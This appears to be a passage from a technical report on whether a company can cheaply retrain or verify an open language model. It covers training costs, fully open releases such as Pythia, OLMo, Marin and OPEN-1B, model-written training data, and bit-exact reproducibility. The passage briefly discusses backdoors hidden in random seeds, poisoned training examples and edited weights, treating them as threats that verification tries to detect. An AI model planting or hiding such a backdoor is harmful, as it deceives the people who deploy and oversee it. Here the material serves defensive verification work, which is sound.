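Part of the gap is due to money. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as many tokens. At Ai2's speed and price, that much pretraining would cost about \$12 million instead of \$2 million. More computing wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because the company would also need six times as much good text that it trusts.

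Their comparison includes no closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. For the previous generation, Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* announcement claims better results on a set of academic benchmarks than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were OpenAI's cheaper models. The strongest closed models come from companies that spend more than a hundred times as much on their final runs as Ai2 did, so a \$2.75 million run can't be expected to match them. If the payment system needs that level of ability, the company can't get it by training from scratch.

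### Falling prices and a rising frontier

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Karpathy calculates, in the post that Willison quotes, that OpenAI's original GPT-2 run cost about \$43,000 in 2019. It used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at \$8 per chip per hour. His own run in January 2026 cost \$73 and scored higher on the same combined set of 22 tests. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year.

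Most of the drop in cost came from needing fewer chip-hours, which fell from 5,376 to 24 because chips are now much faster and training methods are better. The rental price of a chip fell only from \$8 to \$3 an hour. Progress also comes in jumps. In October 2025 nanochat needed about 12 hours to beat GPT-2, and by the end of January 2026 it needed three.

If the same rate applied to Olmo 3 32B, training a model of equal quality would cost about \$1.1 million after one year, \$440,000 after two and \$176,000 after three. This is a bold extrapolation, because the rate comes from a single, very small model that Karpathy and others have worked hard to make cheaper to train. There is less evidence from models closer to 32 billion weights, but it also suggests that costs are falling. Ai2 says that OLMo 2 32B cost a third as much to train as Qwen 2.5 32B and performed similarly.

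Meanwhile, the cost of training the best models has risen. OpenAI's most capable model in 2019, GPT-2, cost \$43,000 to train. In 2024 the company spent about \$500 million on final training runs for several models. Even if the largest accounted for only a quarter of that, the cost of training a leading model rose almost fivefold each year.

Whether the company should wait depends on which of these two trends affects it. A payment system that needs a certain standard of code will need the same standard next year, and by then a replacement as good as Olmo 3 may cost half as much or less. If the company wants its own model to keep up with the third-party models it could download instead, waiting won't help, because those models will also have improved and their developers will have spent more on them.

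## Fully open language models as tests of whether a run can be repeated

The estimate of \$2.75 million for a copy of Olmo 3 32B assumes that people outside Ai2 can repeat what Ai2 did. Fully open models are the best available test of that assumption. An outsider can use their published data and code to train a similar model, but getting the same model is much harder, even before accounting for rounding differences.

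### What a stranger needs

To end up with the developer's weights, a stranger has to put the same text through the same calculations in the same order. That takes:

- The training text, already cut into tokens, in the order in which the model read it.
- The filtering code and the tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. A stranger with the finished token files can train without the filtering code, but can't check how the developer got from web pages to tokens.
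- The configuration: the layout of the network, the batch size, the learning rate at every step, and any change that staff made to these during the run.
- The software versions, and the type and number of processors.
- The random seeds, from which a program generates all its other random numbers, or the starting weights that came out of them.
- Checkpoints and logs, so that the stranger can spot a mistake in the first week and not the eighth.
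- For an assistant, the fine-tuning examples and whatever scored the answers during reinforcement learning. The scorer may be an ordinary program or a second network, called a reward model.

A company that fears backdoors can repeat the developer's run only by using the developer's random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues hid their random-features backdoor in such numbers. If the company wants a replacement model, it should draw its own random numbers, but then its weights will never match the developer's.

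### What the open releases contain

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained half of them on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and half on a copy without near-duplicates. It also published the token files and a script that rebuilds every batch. The script is needed because the Pile has 334 billion tokens and each model was trained on only 300 billion, so no one could tell from the corpus alone which tenth was left out. Someone repeating a run doesn't need the random seeds, because each model's 154 checkpoints include its starting weights and the configuration turns off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

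Ai2 has followed the same approach with larger models. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints for its models, along with tools for rebuilding the order of the data and looking up what the model read at each step. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 promises all the code, data, checkpoints and logs required to reproduce models of up to 32 billion weights. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), outside researchers downloaded OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints from each stage of post-training in September and October 2026, without having to ask for access.

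Ettinger and colleagues note in a footnote that the training mixes Ai2 released for Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what the runs sampled. The mixes account for all the tokens the model trained on, but a document counts as included if the model trained on even one token of it.

*Apertus* (2025) describes two other models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose Swiss developers released the weights, data and code. Marin, a Stanford project that runs its experiments in public, has published a model with 32 billion parameters.

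Some 2026 releases leave out major components. The developers of LightningLM, a 120-billion-parameter model described in *Reversible Foundations* (2026), published the weights and training code, but users have to supply their own data, and some of the evidence of how the weights were produced is in internal logs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides public recipes but no public weights for 48 of its runs, so an outsider can retrain those models but can compare only test scores and training curves. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a more ambitious release, in which the developer, Gensyn, designed the training run so that outsiders can recompute any step exactly.

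| Release | Data and its order | Checkpoints and logs | Post-training | Main obstacle to a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, up to 12B | Token files and a script that rebuilds each batch | 154 checkpoints per model, including the starting weights | None | Part of the Pile is no longer freely available |
| OLMo 2 32B | Published data sets | Checkpoints and logs | A checkpoint for each stage | The base model averages several runs |
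| Olmo 3 32B | Reconstructed mixes | All intermediate checkpoints, and logs | Data, code and a checkpoint for each stage | Merged runs, and some choices by human judgement |
| Apertus 70B | Published data and code | Checkpoints from several phases | Recipe published | Version 1.5 continues from the weights of 1.0 |
| Marin 32B | Named data sets with their exact shares | Public logs and a detailed history | None when Marin wrote its history | Many changes during the run |
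| LightningLM 120B | Users supply their own | Weights public, detailed logs internal | Not part of the released pipeline's description | No training data |

According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the newer 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about two trillion tokens beyond the earlier training. An outsider who doesn't want to trust the starting weights also has to repeat the first run, which used 15 trillion tokens.

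### Runs that changed along the way

Marin's history of its 32-billion-parameter run records changes to both the hardware and the batch size during training. The run started on four groups of Google's TPU chips, which Google could take back at any time. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery from these interruptions as nearly automatic. But as spare chips grew scarce, the team went down to three groups at step 18,500 and cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680, a number divisible by three. At step 21,010 it moved to a reserved cluster of older chips and went back to 8,192.

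Then the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, began to jump. In its public log, the team explains that it tolerated the jumps at first because the run was far ahead of the team's smaller models for the same amount of computation. It later limited the size of each update and tightened the limit, but accidentally switched off one of the safeguards for a few thousand steps. These measures didn't help enough. At step 80,000 the team tried rebuilding the optimizer's memory of past updates, then tried a different optimizer, and discarded both attempts. Finally it added a normalisation layer called QK-Norm to the network and continued from the old weights.

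The order of the data changed as well. Marin computed it with a formula so that it didn't have to store a long list of positions:

$$p(x) = (a x + b) \bmod N$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the data set, and $a$ has no common factor with $N$, so every item comes up exactly once. Anyone who knows $a$, $b$ and $N$ can rebuild the whole sequence. But if $a$ is very small, consecutive draws are close together in the file, and the model may train on similar documents for a long stretch. Late in the final phase, the training loss shifted abruptly while the loss on held-out text stayed steady, and the team attributed this to the shuffle. They went back to step 160,000 and retrained the last 32,000 steps with a better shuffle based on a Feistel network, which repeatedly mixes the two halves of a number's bits.

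That restart also removed a mistake from the last phase, whose first version had trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The team had already corrected the code to leave out the test file, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old data, so an outsider who ran the corrected code would have got different data from that used in the run. The team noticed because the model did unusually badly on GSM8K in one question format, scoring about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. Poisoned examples with a well-chosen trigger would not have produced such a noticeably low score.

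Marin recorded all these changes, so an outsider could in principle follow them. Other developers have recorded less. BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, also ran into trouble during training. According to Biderman and colleagues, its developers rewound training and skipped the text that caused the trouble, which left small, undocumented differences in the models' training data.

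Ai2's runs went more smoothly, but the Olmo 3 weights don't come from a single sequence of training steps. For midtraining, Ai2 ran the same 100-billion-token stage twice with different seeds and averaged the results, because the average scored better than either. After the long-context stage, it averaged the last three checkpoints. In the first stage of post-training, the team chose among candidates partly by asking them "vibe-test" questions, then merged two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. Someone who retrains the model can copy these decisions but can't assume they suit the new weights, because the checkpoint that did best at Ai2 might not do best again.

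### Data that moves or disappears

In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had hosts take down copies of the Pile because part of it came from a pirate book site. Copies without those books still circulate, but EleutherAI trained Pythia on data that included them. Anyone hoping to repeat the training exactly needs EleutherAI's token files.

The Apertus team deleted pages whose owners had blocked crawlers, including pages it had collected before the block. So an outsider who rebuilds the corpus from raw web crawls using today's blocking rules will get a different set of pages.

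Model names aren't stable either. EleutherAI renamed the Pythia models in January 2023, changing 1.3B to 1.4B, and in March it overwrote the first version of the suite with a second one. A company should record the hash of any model or data file it downloads instead of relying on the name.

Licences can also lead a developer to replace a data set. Ai2 liked SwallowMath, a set of web pages on mathematics rewritten by one of Meta's Llama models, but its licence carried extra restrictions, so Ai2 made its own version by giving the same instructions to Alibaba's Qwen3. It tested each version by briefly training a model further on a mixture of that version and web text. The copy raised scores on the MATH benchmark by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original, though Ai2 had more tokens of the copy. For a similar set of Python code, changing the model but keeping the instructions roughly halved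 the benefit. The copy raised scores on a programming benchmark by 5.0 points, against 10.3 for the original.

### What happened when people retrained

EleutherAI trained the whole Pythia suite twice. In the first version, three of the model sizes used batches twice as large as the others, and the two largest followed a different learning-rate schedule. Biderman and colleagues made these settings the same for all models, added a faster method for computing attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another), and trained everything again. They repeated all their analyses and confirmed that the changes did not significantly affect their findings.

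This is a good sign for the stability of scientific conclusions, but the recipe changed between the versions, and the Pythia paper reports no comparison of the weights. According to its list of changes, the models with 70 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights differ between the versions only in the attention method and in how often the program saved checkpoints, so those pairs come closest to a true repeat. Pythia's developers also retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs after changing most of the pronouns in the text to feminine ones, so a Pythia run can be resumed partway through.

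The smallest Pythia model took 510 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia's older A100, or about \$1,000 at \$2 an hour. The 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 GPU-hours. A company planning to train a 32-billion-parameter model could repeat the smallest Pythia run first to find out whether its team can follow a published recipe.

Outsiders have mostly worked from less complete materials. OpenAI described GPT-2's training text in 2019 but didn't publish it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt it that year by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, trained a model of the same size, and reported similar scores on most of the text they tested. Karpathy's \$73 model beats GPT-2 on a combined set of tests, but he used newer data and methods, so he didn't reproduce GPT-2's training. Google published the code for producing T5's training text but not the text itself. Biderman and colleagues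 note that Dodge and others later ran the code and released the result.

Meta's LLaMA led to the best-known rebuilding effort. Meta's 2023 paper named the data sources and their proportions but left out some details of the filtering. The company Together and its partners filled the gaps with their own choices and released RedPajama, a corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Together's own 7-billion-parameter model scored about four points below LLaMA on a broad set of benchmarks. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at Berkeley trained OpenLLaMA on the same corpus with Meta's architecture and training schedule, and by their own tests it matched LLaMA on most tasks. But the tokenizer in their first version merged repeated spaces, which Python uses to structure programs, so the model was poor at code and would have been an unsuitable replacement in a payment system.

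DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 without the training data or code. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts in three steps, ending with a full pipeline from a base model to a reasoning model. By May 2025 it had announced the first step, a set of 350,000 checked answers and a 7-billion-parameter model that it considered about as good as DeepSeek's own small version. But R1 had written the answers, and Hugging Face's model started from Alibaba's weights, so this step distilled R1's behaviour into another developer's network and was not an independent run.

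All these teams judged success by benchmark scores or by whether their findings held up. That is the right test for someone who wants a useful replacement, but it can't rule out a backdoor in the original, because a backdoor needn't affect ordinary scores.

### How much of the training text other models wrote

A company that reproduces Olmo 3 or Marin avoids the weights of the third-party model it was offered, but it is still exposed to other people's models, because both developers trained on text that language models had written. The table gives the share of training data from sources the developers mark as synthetic, calculated from their own lists.

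| Training stage | Size | Share marked as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, the whole run | 300 billion tokens | None |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | None |
| Olmo 3 32B, midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 57.5% |
| Marin 32B, main phases | 5.4 trillion tokens | 30.4% |
| Marin 32B, final phase | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 21.3% |

About five points of the midtraining figure come from Flan, which puts existing benchmark questions into templates, so 52.5% is a better estimate of the share written by language models. Roughly 2% of all the text used in Olmo 3 32B's base training came from sources marked as synthetic. Marin's share was about 29%, or 1.9 trillion tokens, nearly all of it web text that NVIDIA had rewritten with a language model.

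The zero for Olmo 3's pretraining slightly understates the influence of other models. Academic documents make up 13.6% of the text, and Ai2 converted them from PDFs with olmOCR, a transcription model it had built on one of Alibaba's models. Ai2 also used Google's Gemma to help decide which of these documents to drop for privacy reasons. The filter that graded web pages was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text. These models mostly selected or transcribed text rather than composed it, but each could still influence what went into Olmo 3's training text. Ordinary web pages up to the end of 2024 also contain unlabelled model-written text.

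Post-training depends far more on outside models. Ai2 fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.25 million examples, and language models wrote nearly all the answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B alone wrote about 78% of them. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests for checking code. Ai2 filtered out answers that mentioned other developers or reflected Chinese political values, which shows that it expected its model to pick up some traits from the models that wrote the answers. This kind of filter misses traits that its designers didn't think to look for.

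This partly defeats the company's purpose in retraining. If the company distrusts Alibaba and the 32-billion-parameter model on offer is Alibaba's, a faithful copy of Olmo 3 would still learn from well over a million answers by an Alibaba model. The run would not be independent of Alibaba, whether or not a hidden behaviour could spread through those answers.

Leaving the text out would make the model much less capable. Midtraining raised the 32-billion-parameter model's combined code score from 29.8 to 39.7 and its maths score from 48.4 to 69.7. Some of that gain came from good web pages, human-written code and the merging of two runs, so the figures are an upper limit on the loss. The company could instead have a model it trusts write replacement text. Ai2 did this on a small scale for the long-context stage, where its own OLMo 2 wrote the added exercises. But OLMo 2 had itself trained on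 text from outside models, so the new model would still depend on them indirectly.

### The argument over "open source AI"

Developers and campaigners disagree about how much a developer must publish before it can call a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system." The developer must say where to get any publicly available data, but may describe the rest without releasing it.

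The initiative's main argument is that developers often can't lawfully share their data. A hospital may train a model on patient records that it must never publish, and some countries let developers train on copyrighted text that they aren't allowed to redistribute. A rule requiring the release of all training data would exclude these models regardless of their developers' intentions, and might leave only a few models trained entirely on public text.

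Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy reply that this abandons what made the term useful, because open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to study and rebuild it, which for a model includes the data. Marin agrees and reserves "open source" for models with public weights, code and data, none of them under restrictive licences. It also calls openness a spectrum and credits NVIDIA with publishing a good deal about models that don't meet this standard. The Apertus developers' standard also covers recipes and the values meant to guide the model's behaviour.

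A company that wants to check a developer's run needs the training data itself, as the critics argue, because it can't recompute a training step on text it doesn't have. A company that trains its own replacement needs the original data less, because it plans to choose and vet its own. A good description may be enough to guide it. The LLaMA paper's description, for example, guided the creation of RedPajama, the dataset used to train OpenLLaMA. The files would still be better, because the company can hash and examine a file but has to take a description on trust.

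## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

Even with the developer's data, code and settings, a second training run usually ends with different weights because computers round. They store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers it can hold are 8 apart, so it rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000. As a result,

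$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

The two sums differ only in the order of the additions. Rounding is coarser still in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many developers use for training. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256.

Such differences add up over a whole run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software and random seed, with the software's deterministic settings switched on. Runs on the same type of GPU gave identical weights every time, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on.

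The first kind of run is deterministic but not bitwise reproducible. Determinism is enough for a developer hunting for a bug. An outsider checking the developer's weights needs either bitwise reproducibility or the same hardware.

### Where the differences come from

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums of products. A GPU splits these sums among thousands of threads and combines the subtotals. The split depends on the chip, the software library and the shape of the matrices.

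*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much the order of addition matters. The company took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. But when it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, it got the same bits every time. The GPU splits a sum by fixed rules, so the roundings stay the same as long as the inputs, chip and software do.

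The shape of a model's input matrices can change unnoticed, because a server processes several questions at once and the number depends on how busy it is. When the shape changes, the library may split the sums differently. Thinking Machines sent one question to a model 1,000 times, with the model always picking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Richard Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so one changed token gives it different text to learn from.

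The chip matters because part of the summing happens in fixed circuits that no software setting can change. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) probed the Tensor Cores, the units on Nvidia's GPUs that do most matrix multiplication. On the A100, a Tensor Core adds 16 products to a running total in two groups of eight, one after the other. On the newer H100, it adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. They also give a short sum that comes to 0.0020, the correct answer, on an A100 and to 0 on another Nvidia GPU, the L40S. They don't explain this difference, which is puzzling because they found that GPUs of the L40S's generation add in the same way as the A100.

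The other causes are:

- Fused multiply-add. A processor can compute $a \times b + c$ with one instruction that rounds once, or with two instructions that each round. Suppose it keeps three decimal digits and computes $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$. The exact product is 1.0201, so a single instruction gives 0.0001. With two instructions, the product first becomes 1.02 and the result is 0. Compilers for different chips make different choices here.
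- Very small numbers. Below about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, single precision has only subnormal numbers, which have fewer digits and are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
- Exponentials and similar functions. The standard for floating-point arithmetic prescribes how to round sums and products, but leaves manufacturers free to approximate exponentials and sines. The results can also change with the version of the maths library.
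- Random number generators. The same seed gives three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Srivastava and colleagues found that one of PyTorch's random functions varied for long inputs even with the same seed, and wrote a replacement.
- Atomic operations. In an atomic addition, many threads add to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. That order depends on things like memory traffic and the temperature of the chip, so two runs on the same machine can differ. A language model normally needs no atomic additions to write text. But a widely used program for the attention layers, FlashAttention, uses them in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients. One common alternative avoids them at the price of 40% more arithmetic.
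- Batch order. The programs that load training data usually divide the documents among the GPUs, so a run on 40 GPUs may group them into different batches from a run on 48.
- Communication between GPUs. In every step, the GPUs add up their gradients over a network. The order in which Nvidia's communication library does this depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. When Gensyn, the developer of OPEN-1B, added the same gradients on a single device, its result agreed with the library's to about one part in $10^{11}$, which is still not a match.

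### Repeating a run on the same kind of machine

PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to train models, has a deterministic mode. It replaces operations that vary from run to run with slower ones that don't, where these exist. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, examined these options and also tried running models on a chip from the company Groq that is deterministic by design. They used the chip only for inference (running a finished model). The first author worked for a Groq subsidiary.

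Deterministic mode is not enough for reinforcement learning, where the training program also has to generate answers and score them. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training library verl handles this. The library fixes all random seeds, turns on PyTorch's deterministic mode, and makes each answer independent of the others the server is processing at the same time. It also gives every request a fixed priority, so that arrival times don't affect the schedule. If a separate reward model scores the answers, verl makes it score them one at a time.

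Two identical runs then produce reward curves that match bit for bit. This usually reduces speed by 10% to 30% without a reward model, and can reduce it much more with one. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and verl only prints a warning when a run uses them. Hu and colleagues recommend the feature for debugging and research, not for production training. The feature also doesn't work when a model uses outside tools over several turns, because the tools take a different time on each run, which changes the order of requests. The company that needs code for a payment system might well want to train its model this way, by letting it write a program, run the tests and try again, but it couldn't repeat that stage exactly with verl.

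Inference is easier to repeat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used unmodified software with no deterministic settings and got identical bits whenever five conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights;
- the way in which the GPUs divide up the model;
- the versions of all the software;
- the number of requests that the GPUs process together.

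Cards of the same type gave the same results even at different cloud providers. The only exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, and Cankaya traced the differences to a decompression program that used atomic additions. Most of the five conditions don't change while a server runs, so the operator only has to record the number of requests for each calculation. Changing the software can have a large effect. Upgrading Nvidia's CUDA toolkit from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

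Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organization, did not test training. In training, the backward pass and the addition of gradients across GPUs may reintroduce atomic operations, but deterministic replacements exist. According to Cankaya, developers of leading models already prefer these replacements because they make training more stable. A checker who rents the same type of GPUs as the developer, arranges them the same way and installs the same software might therefore be able to repeat a training run without any special mathematics.

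### Matching results on different machines

If the checker's hardware differs from the developer's, the training procedure has to correct for differences in rounding. Srivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 by training in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Results from two GPUs first differ in the last digits, so rounding to fewer digits usually removes the difference. This fails when the two values fall on either side of a rounding boundary, because one GPU then rounds up and the other down. To prevent this, the developer's program records which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the checker's program rounds them the same way.

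This gave exact matches between all three GPU types for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log was a bigger problem, taking up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 even after compression, although the checker needed only about 20 of the recorded choices in each step. One step covered 512 tokens, so the log grew by about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 5.5 trillion tokens on which Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 32B would fill more than 200 petabytes, and training a model that size would require recording far more values per token than GPT-2 did.

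The log also gives a dishonest developer some influence over the result, because the checker copies whatever rounding choices it contains. Srivastava and colleagues argue that nobody could plant a particular backdoor this way, because the developer could choose only among models that differ in a few roundings and all come from the agreed data. They leave a full analysis to future work.

Another approach is to specify in advance how every operation rounds. Microsoft's open-source library *RepDL* uses correct rounding, which requires every function to return the representable number closest to the exact answer, and makes results independent of the order in which a machine adds. Gensyn's library RepOps, first described in *Verde* (2025), rewrites common machine learning operations so that all hardware performs the additions in the same order.

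*CertiSum* (2026) points out that the method in *Verde* assumes different chips round alike, which isn't true of low-precision formats, and that it doesn't cover sums between GPUs. Another problem is that any fixed order of additions depends on how many GPUs share the work. *CertiSum* proposes making the sums exact instead. The program splits the numbers into parts that the hardware can multiply without rounding, and checks during the run that nothing has been lost. If no sum is rounded, neither the order of the additions nor the number of GPUs affects the result.

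Badash and colleagues imitate the developer's GPUs on an ordinary processor, without changing how the GPUs run. To use their program, Hawkeye, one needs to know only which GPU the developer used. Hawkeye matched the real hardware in all of 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. But it is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. One step in the main phase of training Gensyn's OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, takes roughly $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, so imitating that step on one M4 Pro would take about seven months. Badash and colleagues expect a GPU version to be faster.

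Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication. Cankaya built a similar emulator for everything a model computes when it processes text, and reproduced a complete forward pass through a model with four billion weights. To emulate the exponential function, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU and stored the results in a four-gigabyte table. Neither emulator covers the backward pass, so neither can yet check a full training step.

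### OPEN-1B, a run that anyone can replay

Gensyn used RepOps for a complete pretraining run and published the result in September 2026. The model, OPEN-1B, trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s for 29.5 days. That is about 34,000 GPU-hours, which would cost \$68,000 at \$2 per GPU-hour. The release includes the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100th step and a tool for replay, which means recomputing recorded training steps to check whether they give the recorded result. The tool runs on ordinary processors, Apple computers and consumer Nvidia cards.

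Gensyn had to control each cause of difference to make this possible. RepOps never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It sets subnormal numbers to zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so and the others can be made to do the same. It replaces every division in the averaging of gradients with multiplication by a stored constant, because Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors round divisions differently. Its random numbers come from a formula that takes only the seed and a position in the sequence, so the 1,000th number is the same however many threads share the work.

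The training data forms a single fixed stream. The program uses random numbers derived from the seed to choose which source supplies the next document and to shuffle the files and the documents within them. It joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,096 tokens. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. A run on fewer GPUs distributes the same windows differently, but each step still uses the same text.

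After every step, the training program computed a hash of the text, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's memory of past updates. A checker can replay a step from the main phase on one device as follows:

1. Load the weights and the optimizer's memory from a checkpoint, and rebuild the step's 1,152 windows from the data and the seed.
2. Do the work of the first of the 48 GPUs, which is six batches of four windows, and add up the gradients in order.
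3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adding each GPU's gradients to a running total, and take the average.
4. Repeat this for the other five machines, and combine the six results in the same pairs as the cluster did.
5. Update the weights, compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The checker has to know how Gensyn arranged the GPUs. Training on the same windows with 40 GPUs would give slightly different weights, because the program would group the gradients differently when adding them. *CertiSum* tries to remove this weakness. Gensyn published a checkpoint only for every 100th step, so a checker who wants to examine a step in between presumably has to work forward from the previous checkpoint.

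Going by Gensyn's speeds, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step from the main phase and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few of the 80,957 steps. It could already check some itself, because technical problems split the run into seven parts. Each time the program resumed from an earlier checkpoint, Gensyn could compare the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals.

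If someone had secretly added poisoned examples during training, or edited the weights between two steps, the hashes would not match. The method also restricts tampering with the starting weights, because they are generated from a public seed. A developer could still try many seeds and keep the one they preferred, though Gensyn used 42, a common choice among programmers. A match doesn't rule out poisoned examples in the published data. Gensyn took its data from four public collections, two-thirds of it from one set of web pages, and relied mostly on filtering by the collections' creators.

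Nine Gensyn employees wrote *OPEN-1B*. Gensyn sells training on a network of other people's GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers can check the work of strangers. *OPEN-1B* also describes RepOps as proprietary. Anyone who checks a Gensyn run with RepOps is relying on Gensyn's own library, and a flaw in that library would affect both the run and the check, much as a backdoored compiler reproduces itself in Thompson's attack. A second team could avoid this problem by writing its own version of the operations. Each operation has exactly one permitted result, so any discrepancy would mean that one of the two versions contains a mistake.

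### What exact repetition costs

Gensyn compared its software with ordinary PyTorch on the same model, data and GPUs. The table gives the speeds in thousands of tokens per second. The int8 column is for the version Gensyn used for OPEN-1B, which does most of its multiplications with 8-bit integers.

| Machines, with 8 H100s each | PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, int8 | Slowdown, bfloat16 | Slowdown, int8 |
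|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2× | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4× | 6.5× |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1× | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8× | 5.2× |

On this cluster, ordinary PyTorch would have trained OPEN-1B in about four days. The slowdown shrinks as the cluster grows, mainly because the slow network between Gensyn's machines held back PyTorch far more than software that was already slow. The table leaves out hashing, which takes about six seconds per step. With hashing, the int8 version on six machines processes 169,400 tokens a second and is 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

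Integers help because adding them involves no rounding, so the order of a sum doesn't matter and the fast circuits of different chips agree. But 8-bit numbers are coarse, and Gensyn had trouble keeping the training stable. In an early version, the gradients in the first layers exploded after about 2,000 training steps. The program was learning the size of the rounding increments along with the weights, and some increments had grown larger than the weights. Gensyn solved this by recalculating the increments from the weights after every update, which took about 2% of the time. The usual remedy, rounding up or down at random, would have required another reproducible source of random numbers.

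The finished model is also worse than one trained in bfloat16. Gensyn trained the same network on the same data with ordinary PyTorch, and that version's final loss was about 0.2 lower than OPEN-1B's. OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text fell from 2.78 to 2.58 between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens, so the gap is about as large as the gain from eight times as much training.

Some of the model's weakness comes from the small amount of data that Gensyn could train on at this speed. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, pretrained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 31.9. OPEN-1B did better on one test of science questions (36.2 against 26.1) but much worse on most of the others.

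For the company that wants a replacement for the 32-billion-parameter model, these slowdowns would be expensive. Ai2's run for Olmo 3 32B took 56 days and cost \$2.75 million. Multiplying that by Gensyn's figures gives:

| Slowdown | Cost | Time on Ai2's 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2× (int8, six machines) | \$14.3 million | 291 days |
| 6.8× (int8, one machine) | \$18.7 million | 381 days |
| 12.2× (bfloat16, one machine) | \$33.6 million | 683 days |

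This estimate is only arithmetic, and nobody has tested it at that scale. The single-machine figures are probably the better guide, because PyTorch reached 40.5% of the GPUs' top speed on one machine, close to the 41% Ai2 reached with its 32-billion-parameter model. The slowdown could be smaller in practice, since Gensyn sees room for faster software. It could also be larger, because Gensyn's method of adding gradients between machines took 3.5 times as long as Nvidia's on six machines, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs many more machines. OPEN-1B has had no post-training, so there is no evidence on what it would take to make those stages reproducible on different hardware.

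The company can avoid most of this expense if it doesn't need to match results on different hardware. To check that none of its own staff tampered with the replacement, a second team could rent the same type of GPU in the same arrangement and repeat part of the run with deterministic settings. If these settings slowed pretraining by the 10% to 30% that Hu and colleagues report for reinforcement learning, the original run would cost between \$3.1 million and \$3.9 million. The company would have to record the software versions and GPU arrangement from the first day, and it would have to be able to rent the same type of GPU again for the check.

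## Checking a developer's training run without repeating all of it

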